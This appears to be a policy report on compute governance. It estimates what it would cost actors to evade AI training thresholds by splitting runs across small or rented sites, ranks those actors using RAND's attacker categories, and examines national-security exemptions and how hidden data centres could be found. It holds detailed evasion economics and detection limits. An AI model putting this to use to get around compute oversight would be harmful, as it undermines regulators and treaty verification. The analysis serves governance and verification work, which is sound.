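The last column is lower than the target in the two larger cases because the small sites force the developer to overtrain, by a factor of 7 at 10^25 FLOP and 51 at 10^26. An actor who spent $3.8 billion would get a model that a competent firm could train in one place with about 2×10^25 FLOP, for about $29 million in rent at $2 an hour. Rahman thinks this measure penalizes moderate overtraining too heavily, since developers often choose it to get smaller models that are cheaper to run, but a factor of 51 is not moderate.

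The run in the third row uses ten times the compute of the one in the second but costs more than 120 times as much. Rahman attributes the jump to the falling efficiency of runs with very many copies, and notes that it would be much smaller if the sites could be larger. So splitting combined with a very low cluster threshold makes 10^26 FLOP this expensive. Evasion is much cheaper in a country that registers only much larger clusters. Faster links also lower the cost of a split run of 10^25 FLOP, which Rahman estimates at $31 million with links of 100 megabits per second, about three times the cost of an unsplit run, and $13 million with links ten times as fast.

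A split run also reaches the EU's legal threshold with less useful computation, because the threshold counts all the computation used in training, even if it didn't improve the model. At 37% efficiency, a split run must perform about 2.7×10^25 FLOP to get 10^25 useful FLOP. A developer who kept the run's total under the EU threshold would therefore get less than 4×10^24 useful FLOP.

The two-year limit flatters the evader in the EU and California cases. Rahman takes it from a formula for the longest run worth starting:

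T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. A run longer than T loses to a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. At today's growth rates, T is about four and a half months. It reaches two years only if a treaty like MIRI's has slowed that growth, and the EU and California thresholds apply in a world without such a treaty. To finish in four and a half months instead of two years, the developer would need more than five times as many chips. This raises the cost of 10^25 FLOP well above $150 million, before counting the extra losses from using more sites. As Rahman argues, six-month runs could still pass the thresholds, but the developer would have to buy much more hardware than the table suggests.

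He acknowledges that he fitted his model to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. With a more pessimistic assumption about sites that share one copy of the model, the quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites falls by almost half. He also assumes that the evader has enough good text, and says that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens. By the standard formula he uses, six operations per parameter per token, his 10^26 run would process more than 200 trillion tokens. No known collection of text is nearly that large, so the evader would have to repeat its data many times and would get a worse model than the table implies.

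The $1.6 million figure is the most reliable, since it involves very few copies and little more than twice the compute of Covenant-72B. The $31 million figure is plausible under a treaty. The $3.8 billion figure mainly shows that, with tiny sites, the method becomes extremely wasteful somewhere between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

### How much compute a dangerous model takes

All three thresholds are guesses at where danger begins, and the best recent evidence suggests that the highest is too high to cover many of the most capable models. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on social media that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were ahead of every earlier model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN quotes an Anthropic statement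 that many of the models took "considerably less", and adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). At $2 an hour per chip, the chip time for such a model would cost less than $139 million.

backslashN calls this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms because it assumes inspectors are watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If the most capable models need less compute than expected, unwatched clusters become dangerous sooner.

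That conclusion may be too strong. Another commenter replied that "most" could be accurate even if Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP. The statement also covers only released models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has kept three newer models internal, and the November one is markedly more capable than anything the company sells. A training total also excludes the experiments Anthropic ran to learn how to train so efficiently. An outsider without those methods would need more compute for the same result, perhaps much more.

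The disclosure matters most for competent firms. A new company that matched Anthropic's efficiency could build a model as good as some of the best of 2026 without reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It would have no reason to split the run, because duties that start at that level would not apply to it. The EU's rules would still apply if training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

Some developers are looking for a measure that stays valid as algorithms improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on a model's loss after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks, and notes that later reinforcement learning does not affect this loss. A limit on loss would also do nothing about a hidden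 run, since nobody outside the project could measure its loss.

Many actors would not need to pretrain a model. The best open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Anyone can download such a model and train it further for a purpose its makers tried to prevent. MIRI's treaty would ban such training above 10^23 FLOP, but that much compute costs only about $140,000 at $2 an hour. Rahman also expects further training to be easier to split than pretraining. The price of compute is therefore almost no barrier to an actor who wants a slightly modified copy of last year's technology. The prices in this section matter for actors who want something better than they can download.

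### How fast the requirements fall

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to a widely quoted figure from *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report (Roodman, 2026). *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example. An OpenAI model released in January 2025 scored 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later another OpenAI model did as well for about 0.04 cents.

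But this is the cost of running a model. A developer can make a small, cheap model perform well by training it for longer, or on a larger model's answers, so it may have taken more compute to train than the expensive model it replaced. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) examined 21,024 posted prices and found that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved each year, but that the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models use more tokens to reach an answer. Roodman tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, which would matter more to an evader than the market-wide prices Zhu measures. Neither figure measures how quickly training compute requirements fall.

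*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about six each year. Because benchmarks go out of date quickly, the paper uses a statistical model to put many benchmarks and AI models on one scale, which allows comparisons between AI models that never took the same tests. Rahman uses an older estimate of a factor of three a year for pretraining alone, the same rate that Scher and Thiergart assumed.

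The table applies both rates to models that would take 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP today. It gives the rent for an unsplit run at a constant $2 an hour. In each cell, the lower figure assumes sixfold yearly gains and the higher figure assumes threefold gains.

| Compute needed today | Rent today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.4 million | $230,000–$460,000 | $39,000–$154,000 | $6,000–$51,000 |
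| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | $2.3–4.6 million | $390,000–$1.5 million | $64,000–$510,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $139 million | $23–46 million | $3.9–15 million | $640,000–$5.1 million |

Given these changes, splitting a run mostly delays an evader. A penalty of 1.5 times sets the evader back about three to four months, and a penalty of six times, Epoch AI's figure for 10,000 nodes, sets them back 12 to 20 months. An actor who can afford to train a model at one site this year can probably afford a split run for an equally good model by the end of next year, or a few months later if progress is slow and there are very many sites. The exception is a run like Rahman's most expensive one, where tiny sites raise the cost so much that a year or two of progress would not make up for it.

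The cost of reaching the legal thresholds falls much more slowly than this. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes the same number of operations however good the algorithms become, so its price falls only as chips improve. Rahman estimates that computation per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year, so a tenfold fall in price takes about seven years. Prices can also rise for a while, as rents did in the winter of 2025–26. Meanwhile, better algorithms bring the abilities that the threshold was meant to catch below it. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need less than the EU's 10^25 in 15 to 25 months, and less than MIRI's 10^24 in about two and a half to four years.

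This second change is more useful to an actor without much money. It makes a capable model affordable and eventually brings the compute needed to train it below the training threshold, so the actor no longer has to hide a large run. A legislature can lower the threshold to keep up, but each tenfold cut means regulating more developers who pose little risk. MIRI's treaty tries to address the cause by restricting research on better algorithms. Rahman assumes the treaty would slow software gains to 50% a year, at which rate compute requirements take nearly six years to fall tenfold.

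The calculations in the table are optimistic for outsiders, because companies keep many of their best methods secret and outsiders don't get all of the yearly gains. A group that relies on published research would make the same progress, but later. How much later depends on what the leading companies publish, what their former employees take with them, and how well the companies protect their secrets from theft.

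## Sorting actors by money, staff and time

Who could pay for a split run depends on its price and on what different kinds of adversary can spend. Computer security specialists have long ranked attackers by their resources, and RAND, an American research organisation, has done so for AI companies. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines what it would take to stop someone from stealing a model's weights, the trained parameters that let a thief run the model without training it. After interviewing 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, RAND sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5.

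### RAND's five categories

| Category | Staff | Time | Budget, up to | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Leading criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
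| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

These budgets are ceilings for a single operation, and an actor may have far more money than it would spend on one theft. The leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, which would cost over $1 billion at the full budget. The budgets also leave out the hacking tools and access an attacker already has. RAND notes that one more attack costs a state much less than building the ability from scratch.

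RAND acknowledges that it combines money, expertise, staff and access into one scale, and that the categories are points on a continuum. OC3 is the most mixed category. It includes both criminal syndicates and disgruntled researchers, who have much less money but can already log in to the company's systems. RAND groups the two because defending against them takes a similar investment.

Nobody seems to have adapted the categories to actors who want to evade compute oversight. RAND's sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), keeps the five definitions unchanged and applies them to another kind of theft. It covers how a company could protect the techniques that make its training efficient.

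The most similar classifications of actors in compute governance don't specify budgets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and states by how each might defeat controls built into a chip. A company might tamper with the chip's firmware, while a non-state group might work out the chip's secret keys from its power use. A state could edit the circuits, but only on a few chips at a time, so the greater danger is that it plants a backdoor at the factory.

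Ansari later decided that one scale was not enough, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) combines three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, end user and someone who modifies a finished model. A skilled deployer poses a different problem from a skilled user because the deployer can lie about which model is running.

### Which category could pay for which run

The table compares Rahman's hardware estimates for sites within MIRI's 16-chip limit with the cost of renting chips at eight larger sites. The rental costs assume $2 per chip-hour and Epoch AI's 1.5-times penalty for splitting the run.

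| Training compute | Hardware for 16-chip sites | Lowest category that could pay | Rent at eight larger sites | Lowest category that could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's proposed ban) | $1.6 million | OC4 | $2.1 million | OC4 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | $31 million | OC5 | $21 million | OC5 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | $3.8 billion | None | $208 million | OC5 |

The two methods give different answers only for 10^26 FLOP. Buying enough hardware for thousands of tiny sites costs almost four times the OC5 budget, whereas renting eight sites costs about a fifth of it. Each rented site would need roughly 1,500 H100s for a year, which is nearly a hundred times MIRI's limit but less than a fiftieth of the cluster size that American developers had to report under Executive Order 14110. An OC5 operation could therefore exceed California's threshold wherever clusters of that size don't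 legally have to be registered.

On tiny sites, the OC5 budget is enough to match the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B but not that of GPT-5. Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost $441 million for the first (3.8×10^25 FLOP) and $2.3 billion for the second (6.6×10^25 FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate). MIRI has since added a memory limit to its definition of a cluster, which would rule out the chips in Rahman's cheapest 10^25 FLOP configuration. Rahman estimates that this raises the cost by about half, while MIRI says it nearly doubles the cost of a large covert run. Under either figure, a 10^25 FLOP run stays within the OC5 budget.

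OC4 looks less able to reach 10^24 FLOP once time and wages are counted. Rahman allows two years for the run, but an OC4 operation lasts one, so it would need about twice the hardware, for a little over $3 million. That is within the $10 million budget, but paying 100 people $100,000 each would use up the whole budget in a year. An OC4 operation can therefore afford the chips only if it employs far fewer people than RAND allows, or if another part of the government pays them.

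An OC3 group could afford slightly less compute than the level at which MIRI would ban training a new model. Its $1 million would rent enough chips for 7×10^23 FLOP at one site, or about 4.8×10^23 FLOP across eight, which is the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Both amounts are well above the 10^23 FLOP at which MIRI would ban further training of an existing model. The OC2 budget of $10,000 would buy slightly less than 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's monitoring would begin.

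These results will not hold for long. Neighbouring categories differ in budget by a factor of 10 or 100, so if better algorithms keep cutting compute requirements sixfold a year, a given level of ability becomes affordable one category down after about 15 months or two and a half years, respectively. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, which is the full gap between the OC5 and OC3 budgets.

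Better hardware gives actors less help in getting past the legal thresholds themselves. Rahman assumes that hardware would improve by only 6% a year under MIRI's treaty. At that rate, it would be about eight years before an actor with an OC3 budget could afford the $1.6 million run.

"None" in the table means that no operation in RAND's scheme has enough money, though a state may still have enough. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, almost the price of Rahman's most expensive run. The OC5 ceiling therefore reflects what a rich state might spend on stealing a model, and such a state might spend more to build one.

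### What a budget leaves out

Some security analysts avoid ranking attackers by money. Duggan, Thomas and colleagues (2007) at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, scored an adversary's commitment and resources separately in *Categorizing Threat*. Commitment covers intensity, stealth and the time the adversary will devote, and resources cover technical staff, knowledge and access. *Categorizing Threat* treats funding only as a multiplier that can raise the other scores. This approach fits compute evasion better than RAND's single scale, because two actors with the same $31 million may differ greatly in what they can do with it.

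Rahman's prices for chips assume that someone will sell them, but a seller may refuse, ask questions or report the order. He expects purchases on this scale by private buyers in market economies to be easy to detect. An actor who cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them, but for the same budget, training is harder to hide on rented chips than on owned ones. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) assumes that a cloud customer controls only its own software, while the provider controls the machine and can watch how the customer uses it. An owner controls all the software and can falsify the records, unless the chips contain tamper-resistant monitoring.

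RAND counts staff as a strength in its scheme, but in a hidden training run every employee is also a possible informant. If each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of exposing the project, ten people working for six months would have a 99.5% chance of keeping it secret. That chance falls to about 90% for 100 people over a year and about 14% for 1,000 people over two years. On these assumptions, an actor with an OC5 workforce would benefit from using as few of its staff as possible.

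The number of people a run needs depends mostly on the number of sites. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, about one for every 50,000 chip-hours, Rahman's two-site run would have about 11 failures in two years, which a couple of technicians could handle. The 10^25 FLOP run, with 34 sites, would have about 190. A 10^26 FLOP run would have 36 failures a day across 4,706 sites, and the technicians alone would be a large group of people who had to keep the run secret.

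States may be much better at keeping such secrets than the one-in-1,000 assumption implies. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The matrix in Sandia's *Red Team Metrics* (2008) also allows for large teams that stay hidden, since its most dangerous type of adversary has hundreds of technical staff and a high score for stealth. But a hacking team, unlike a distributed training project, has no scattered sites to maintain.

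The staff described in RAND's definitions also have the wrong skills for distributed training. The definitions call for people experienced in cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations, but none requires experience training a large model. A competent intelligence agency could therefore still waste its chips on failed training runs. It might steal some of the missing knowledge. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even an OC1 attacker could feasibly use some of the routes to a company's methods, such as exposed passwords or careless former employees. But an agency that stole a description of a technique would still have to get the technique working itself.

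Legal exposure varies even more than skill, since a state may not face any court, while a company can lose its directors, assets and licences. The size of the penalty also affects whether evasion is worth paying for. California's SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million for violations, according to Rahman. Splitting a rented run of 10^26 FLOP across eight sites would add about $70 million to its cost, so no firm would do it just to avoid that fine.

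Whether an actor minds being caught also matters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes covert adversaries, who will spend heavily to defeat a control but want nobody to find out, from open ones, who don't care. Only a covert adversary has much reason to split a training run across sites, since an open one can avoid the extra cost by using a single large site.

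### Whether the actor wants to train a model

The categories are least useful for judging motive, because they were designed to assess model theft. An actor with OC4 or OC5 resources can use them to steal a model instead of training one. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, many times the whole OC4 budget. A successful theft would cost much less than training such a model, and the thief would not need a training cluster.

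An actor can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers who distill American models save their own limited compute for other uses. Other actors may get more from a weak model by letting it reason longer or try many times. Ansari raises the possibility, without measuring it, that an ability which normally takes 10^26 FLOP of training might then take only 10^24. At Rahman's prices, that would cut the cost of training from $3.8 billion to $1.6 million.

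Many attackers need none of this, because they can use a commercial model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says that AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations it describes. In one, a Russian espionage group had built a system that automatically rebuilt and redeployed its hacking tools whenever security software detected them. This shows that a capable, state-linked group found it worthwhile to use someone else's model. It doesn't show that no group trains its own, because such a report would be unlikely to detect one that did.

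### Columns for comparing actors

A useful comparison therefore needs at least six columns: money, access to chips, how many people must keep quiet and for how long, skill in training models, legal exposure, and desire to train a model. RAND's budgets cover only the money column, and only for two of the four classes of actor. A dash marks a cell that needs other evidence.

| Actor | Money, by RAND's budgets | Access to chips | People who must keep quiet | Training skill | Legal exposure | Wish to train |
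|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | OC4 to OC5: enough for 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP on tiny sites, or 10^26 on larger rented ones | — | — | — | — | — |
| Large AI firms | No category | — | — | — | — | — |
| Funded non-state groups | OC3: just short of 10^24 FLOP | — | — | — | — | — |
| Volunteer collectives | No category | — | — | — | — | — |

RAND's scheme has no category for large AI firms because they are the victims in it. Some of them spend far more than $1 billion on chips, so money would not stop them from splitting a training run. Collectives don't fit the scheme either, because their main resource is other people's hardware. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the compute used for Covenant-72B would have cost about $670,000, but a project that pools its members' machines need not raise that sum.

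The entry for funded groups is the least reliable in the table. RAND's $1 million is a guess at what such a group would spend on one theft, and some armed and criminal organisations have much larger incomes. A group willing to spend $2 million could buy the hardware for 10^24 FLOP if it found a seller and people who could use it.

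## State AI projects exempt from domestic rules

A government that trains an AI model for military or intelligence use rarely needs to evade a domestic regulator. The main rules on AI development in Europe, the United States and China either exempt national security work or apply only once a model reaches the public. An agency outside those rules could train a model of any size in one building. Splitting a run of 10^26 FLOP across eight sites would cost it about $70 million more without removing any legal obligation. A state's need for concealment therefore depends on how complete the exemptions are and who else might be watching.

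### What each law leaves out

The European Union's AI Act explicitly excludes AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" (Article 2(3), reproduced as amended in July in Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope*). The same article preserves member states' powers over national security. The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the exclusion: the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of member states, and public international law is a better framework for regulating military AI (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*).

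The Act's duties on general-purpose models, including those above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, fall on providers who place them on the EU market. An army that trains a model for itself does not do that, so it avoids these duties even if the exclusion, which covers AI systems, is read strictly as not covering models. The Act also excludes research and development before a model goes on the market. Even if Andrš is right that the Act can bind companies that keep their models in-house, member states would keep their powers over national security. Those powers do not protect a health ministry, which could have the same duties as a company if it trained a model and offered it to hospitals.

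The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, treats national security and defence differently in its Framework Convention on AI. Under Article 3(2), a country "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption". The clause's conditions concern human rights and democracy, and the convention sets no compute threshold, so even a state that applied it in full to its intelligence agencies would not have to report how many chips they used.

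In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large training runs and owners to report large clusters, and left military and intelligence AI to a separate memorandum. A company could have avoided the cluster rule by splitting its hardware. The White House defined a reportable cluster as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Two linked sites of 60,000 H100s each would not have counted. The company would still have had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, wherever it kept the chips.

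The separate *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) relied on internal controls. It required each agency to have a chief AI officer, a governance board and an annual inventory of its high-impact uses of AI, and directed agencies to set up a waiver process. The AI Safety Institute, the civilian body that tested companies' models, had no role in evaluating systems for the government's national security use. The unclassified text did not require agencies to count training FLOP.

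The same memorandum gave the Department of Energy 180 days to start a pilot project on "federated" AI for training at the scale of the most advanced models. The project's stated purpose was to evaluate performance and efficiency, so the American government was interested in training across separate resources for reasons unrelated to concealment.

President Trump replaced this memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allows agencies to "develop AI technologies internally" where commercial products are unsuitable for security or mission reasons. It also orders a plan for high-security AI computing facilities, a policy on governance and reporting for national security systems, and a classified annex. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, complains that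 agencies get little information on how to protect constitutional rights. The governance policy could still be strict, but the officials who write it belong to the same executive branch as the agencies it governs.

Three days earlier, the president had signed an order on private developers, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It calls for a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the two June directives as a turn towards caution. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and notes that, as of October, the administration had not published its terms. The scheme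 may put pressure on companies, but it puts none on a classified government project. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), itself an intelligence agency, decides which models the scheme covers.

California's SB 53 probably cannot reach a federal project either. It imposes duties on any "person" who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, and the chapter's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not define "person". The state's attorney general could argue that a federal agency is a person, but under a constitutional rule dating back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), a state may not regulate the federal government directly unless Congress clearly consents. The law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Its fines apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, a criterion that does not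 fit a spy agency well.

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A Chinese military laboratory therefore does not need a national security exemption to train a model of any size, provided it does not open the model to the public. The Measures also set no compute threshold.

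None of these rules gives a domestic inspector the right to examine the compute behind a classified state training run. Vogiatzoglou (2024) points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that EU data protection law can still apply to a security project, for example if private companies first collected the personal data it uses. A data protection authority might then ask what was in the training set, but it would have no particular reason to ask how many chips processed the data or where they were.

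### Defence contractors and models with two uses

Governments rarely build advanced AI alone. NSPM-11 favours adapting commercial or open-source technology, with internal development as the fallback. The exemptions therefore matter most when a private firm does the training. The table shows how each law seems to treat a firm that trains a model for the armed forces and later sells it to civilians.

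| Rule | While only the armed forces use the model | Once the firm sells it to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exempt | Covered, and all earlier training compute counts |
| Council of Europe convention | Exempt as national defence | Covered, by whatever measures the country has chosen for private firms |
| California's SB 53 | Covered above 10^26 FLOP, except where the contract conflicts | Covered above 10^26 FLOP |
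| China's Interim Measures | Exempt | Covered if the public in mainland China can use it |

While governments were negotiating the EU's AI Act, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) complained that a draft left unclear whether firms would be exempt if they built military AI on their own initiative and then looked for a government buyer. The adopted wording seems to exempt them, because it depends on the system's purpose and not on who makes or orders it.

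Vogiatzoglou thinks the EU's Court of Justice could still disagree. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court held that the national security exception covers only government activity that involves no private actors. Under a similar ruling on the AI Act, the Act would apply to defence contractors but not to a state's own laboratories. A government that wanted to keep a project away from regulators could then hire the engineers and run the training itself, which would be simpler than spreading it across several contractors.

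California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. A firm that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP for the Pentagon is a frontier developer under the text of the law, and would normally have to publish a transparency report before handing the model over. It could redact details to protect national security, but would have to keep the unredacted version for five years. A secrecy clause in the contract might cancel the duty to publish. A large firm also has a separate duty to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, which might survive unless the contract ruled that out too. Because the Pentagon helps write the contract, it has a good deal of control over how much California learns.

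Labelling a commercial project as defence work would do little to exempt it from the EU's AI Act, because the exemption requires an exclusively military, defence or national security purpose. Under *Recital 24*, the Act covers a system sold for both military and civilian purposes, and an exempt system loses its exemption if someone uses it for ordinary policing, even temporarily. An army can, however, adapt a civilian model without bringing its military use under the Act. Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers with both military and civilian customers to need two versions of a system, and doubts that building one solely to avoid the Act would be profitable.

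However, a state could train a model under the exemption and give it to a favoured company years later. The company would have to declare the training compute, but no regulator would have watched the run, and the records might be classified. This could weaken compute oversight considerably. The effect would be the same if the state had trained the model in one place, so distributed training does not cause the problem.

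### Checks inside the state

Legislators, auditors and inspectors general may know about projects that no AI regulator can see. American law requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, although for the most sensitive covert actions he can limit notice to eight members of Congress. Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, can examine classified programmes. The defence secretary can block some of their audits on national security grounds, but must then tell Congress why.

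These checks work best on policies that outsiders know about. After the president signed NSPM-11, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. She was responding to a published memorandum. If a training run were mentioned only in the classified annex, no one outside the small group who knew about it could demand hearings.

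Spending may reveal a project more reliably, but only if the project needs new hardware. Renting the chips for 10^26 FLOP would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is less than 4% of what the Defense Department set aside for cyber operations in 2020, so an agency could probably fit it into an existing budget line. Budget committees are much more likely to ask about a purchase of the 29,000 H100s needed to finish the run in 100 days, which would cost about $900 million at MIRI's 2025 price, excluding the building and its power supply.

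Distributed training might help a state agency that already has several modest clusters, because the agency could link them instead of asking legislators for a new one. This is the best case for using distributed training domestically. An agency that had to buy the chips anyway could hide the spending by splitting the purchases into many small contracts, and could still put all the hardware in one building so that training lost no efficiency.

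A legislature can fund a huge secret project without most of its members knowing what it is for. During the Second World War, Congress paid for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, while only a few congressional leaders knew the money's purpose, even though the project had enormous plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. A similar project would probably face more questions from Congress today, because the country was then at war and the modern intelligence committees did not yet exist. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and no independent legislature can demand their accounts.

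Even a well-informed committee would have no compute limit to enforce. It could cut a project's funding, a stronger power than most AI regulators have, but it might just as easily increase the funding. Contractors are also a weak check, because NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval.

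### Exempt projects and foreign rivals

A state might want to hide a training run even if it is legal at home and exempt from reporting, because foreign intelligence agencies could still discover it. Soviet spies learned of the Manhattan Project while most of Congress knew nothing about it. Under NSPM-11, American intelligence agencies must prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including its hardware and data centres, and other governments presumably do the same.

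Supporters of the exemption view can reply that a rival who finds such a project has not caught anyone breaking a rule, because no treaty currently limits training compute. The United States announced its plan for secure AI facilities in a public memorandum, so it evidently does not think their existence must be secret. It will want to protect the work inside them, but it can do that at one site with guards, classification and secure networks. The reply is convincing as long as rivals only watch. If a government expected a rival to sabotage the facility, or expected the rival to speed up its own programme in response, it would have a reason to hide the project even if domestic law exempted it.

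A treaty that bound states would change this by giving governments a compute limit and foreign inspections to evade. It would have to cover military and intelligence chips explicitly, because a defence clause like the one in the Council of Europe's AI convention would leave the most capable state projects exempt. The preamble to the EU AI Act says international law is the appropriate framework for regulating military AI, but international law does not yet limit how much compute an army may use.

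A country could also pass a law without the exemption and give security clearances to the people who enforce it. The United States did something similar for nuclear weapons plants in 1988, when Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. This independent body can inspect the Energy Department's secret sites and recommend changes but not order them. A similar board for AI would give an agency its first domestic reason to hide a training run. If the board could also read the agency's purchase records, it could count the chips, and an agency that split its run would have more chips to account for.

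## Whether a state could hide a whole data centre from treaty inspectors

A treaty on training compute would give other states the right to inspect a country whose own laws exempt its military projects. Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their proposed agreement because its leading members, the United States and China, would not trust each other. Besides sending inspectors, each could use its own satellites and signals interception, which arms-control specialists call national technical means. The exemption view assumes that a cheating government could still run a covert data centre, a facility that has all its chips in one place and is hidden by its operator from those entitled to know about it. If so, the government has no reason to pay the extra cost of splitting a training run across several sites.

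Whether a state could hide a whole data centre depends mostly on the site's size. A site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents is near the smallest that open-source researchers can reliably find in satellite images, even undisguised. A site that size is already large enough to exceed nearly every training limit in force or proposed.

### What satellites can find

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and cooling equipment is the main thing that makes a data centre look different from other buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* describes how smaller sites are harder to recognise this way. The last column of the table below adds how much training each site could do in a year.

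| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it appears | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on very large buildings | 1.3×10^26 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 1.3×10^25 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings | 1.3×10^24 |

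The largest of these sites stands out because it has a row of cooling towers beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive feature on the outside.

In a year, a single site with 10,000 H100s would perform about 1.3×10^26 FLOP (4×10^14 × 10,000 × 3.15×10^7 seconds). This exceeds California's threshold, the EU's and the limit in MIRI's proposed ban. The two most permissive proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, which the site would take nearly eight years to reach. A state could break a stricter limit from a smaller building. One site with 1,000 chips, and cooling equipment like a supermarket's, would pass the EU's threshold in less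 than ten months, and one container with 100 chips would pass MIRI's limit in the same time.

A site of 10,000 chips might even produce a competitive model, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than such a site could provide. A covert team would also have to match Anthropic's methods, but Rahman's judgement that nobody can hide a data centre big enough for the most advanced models looks less certain than it did in May.

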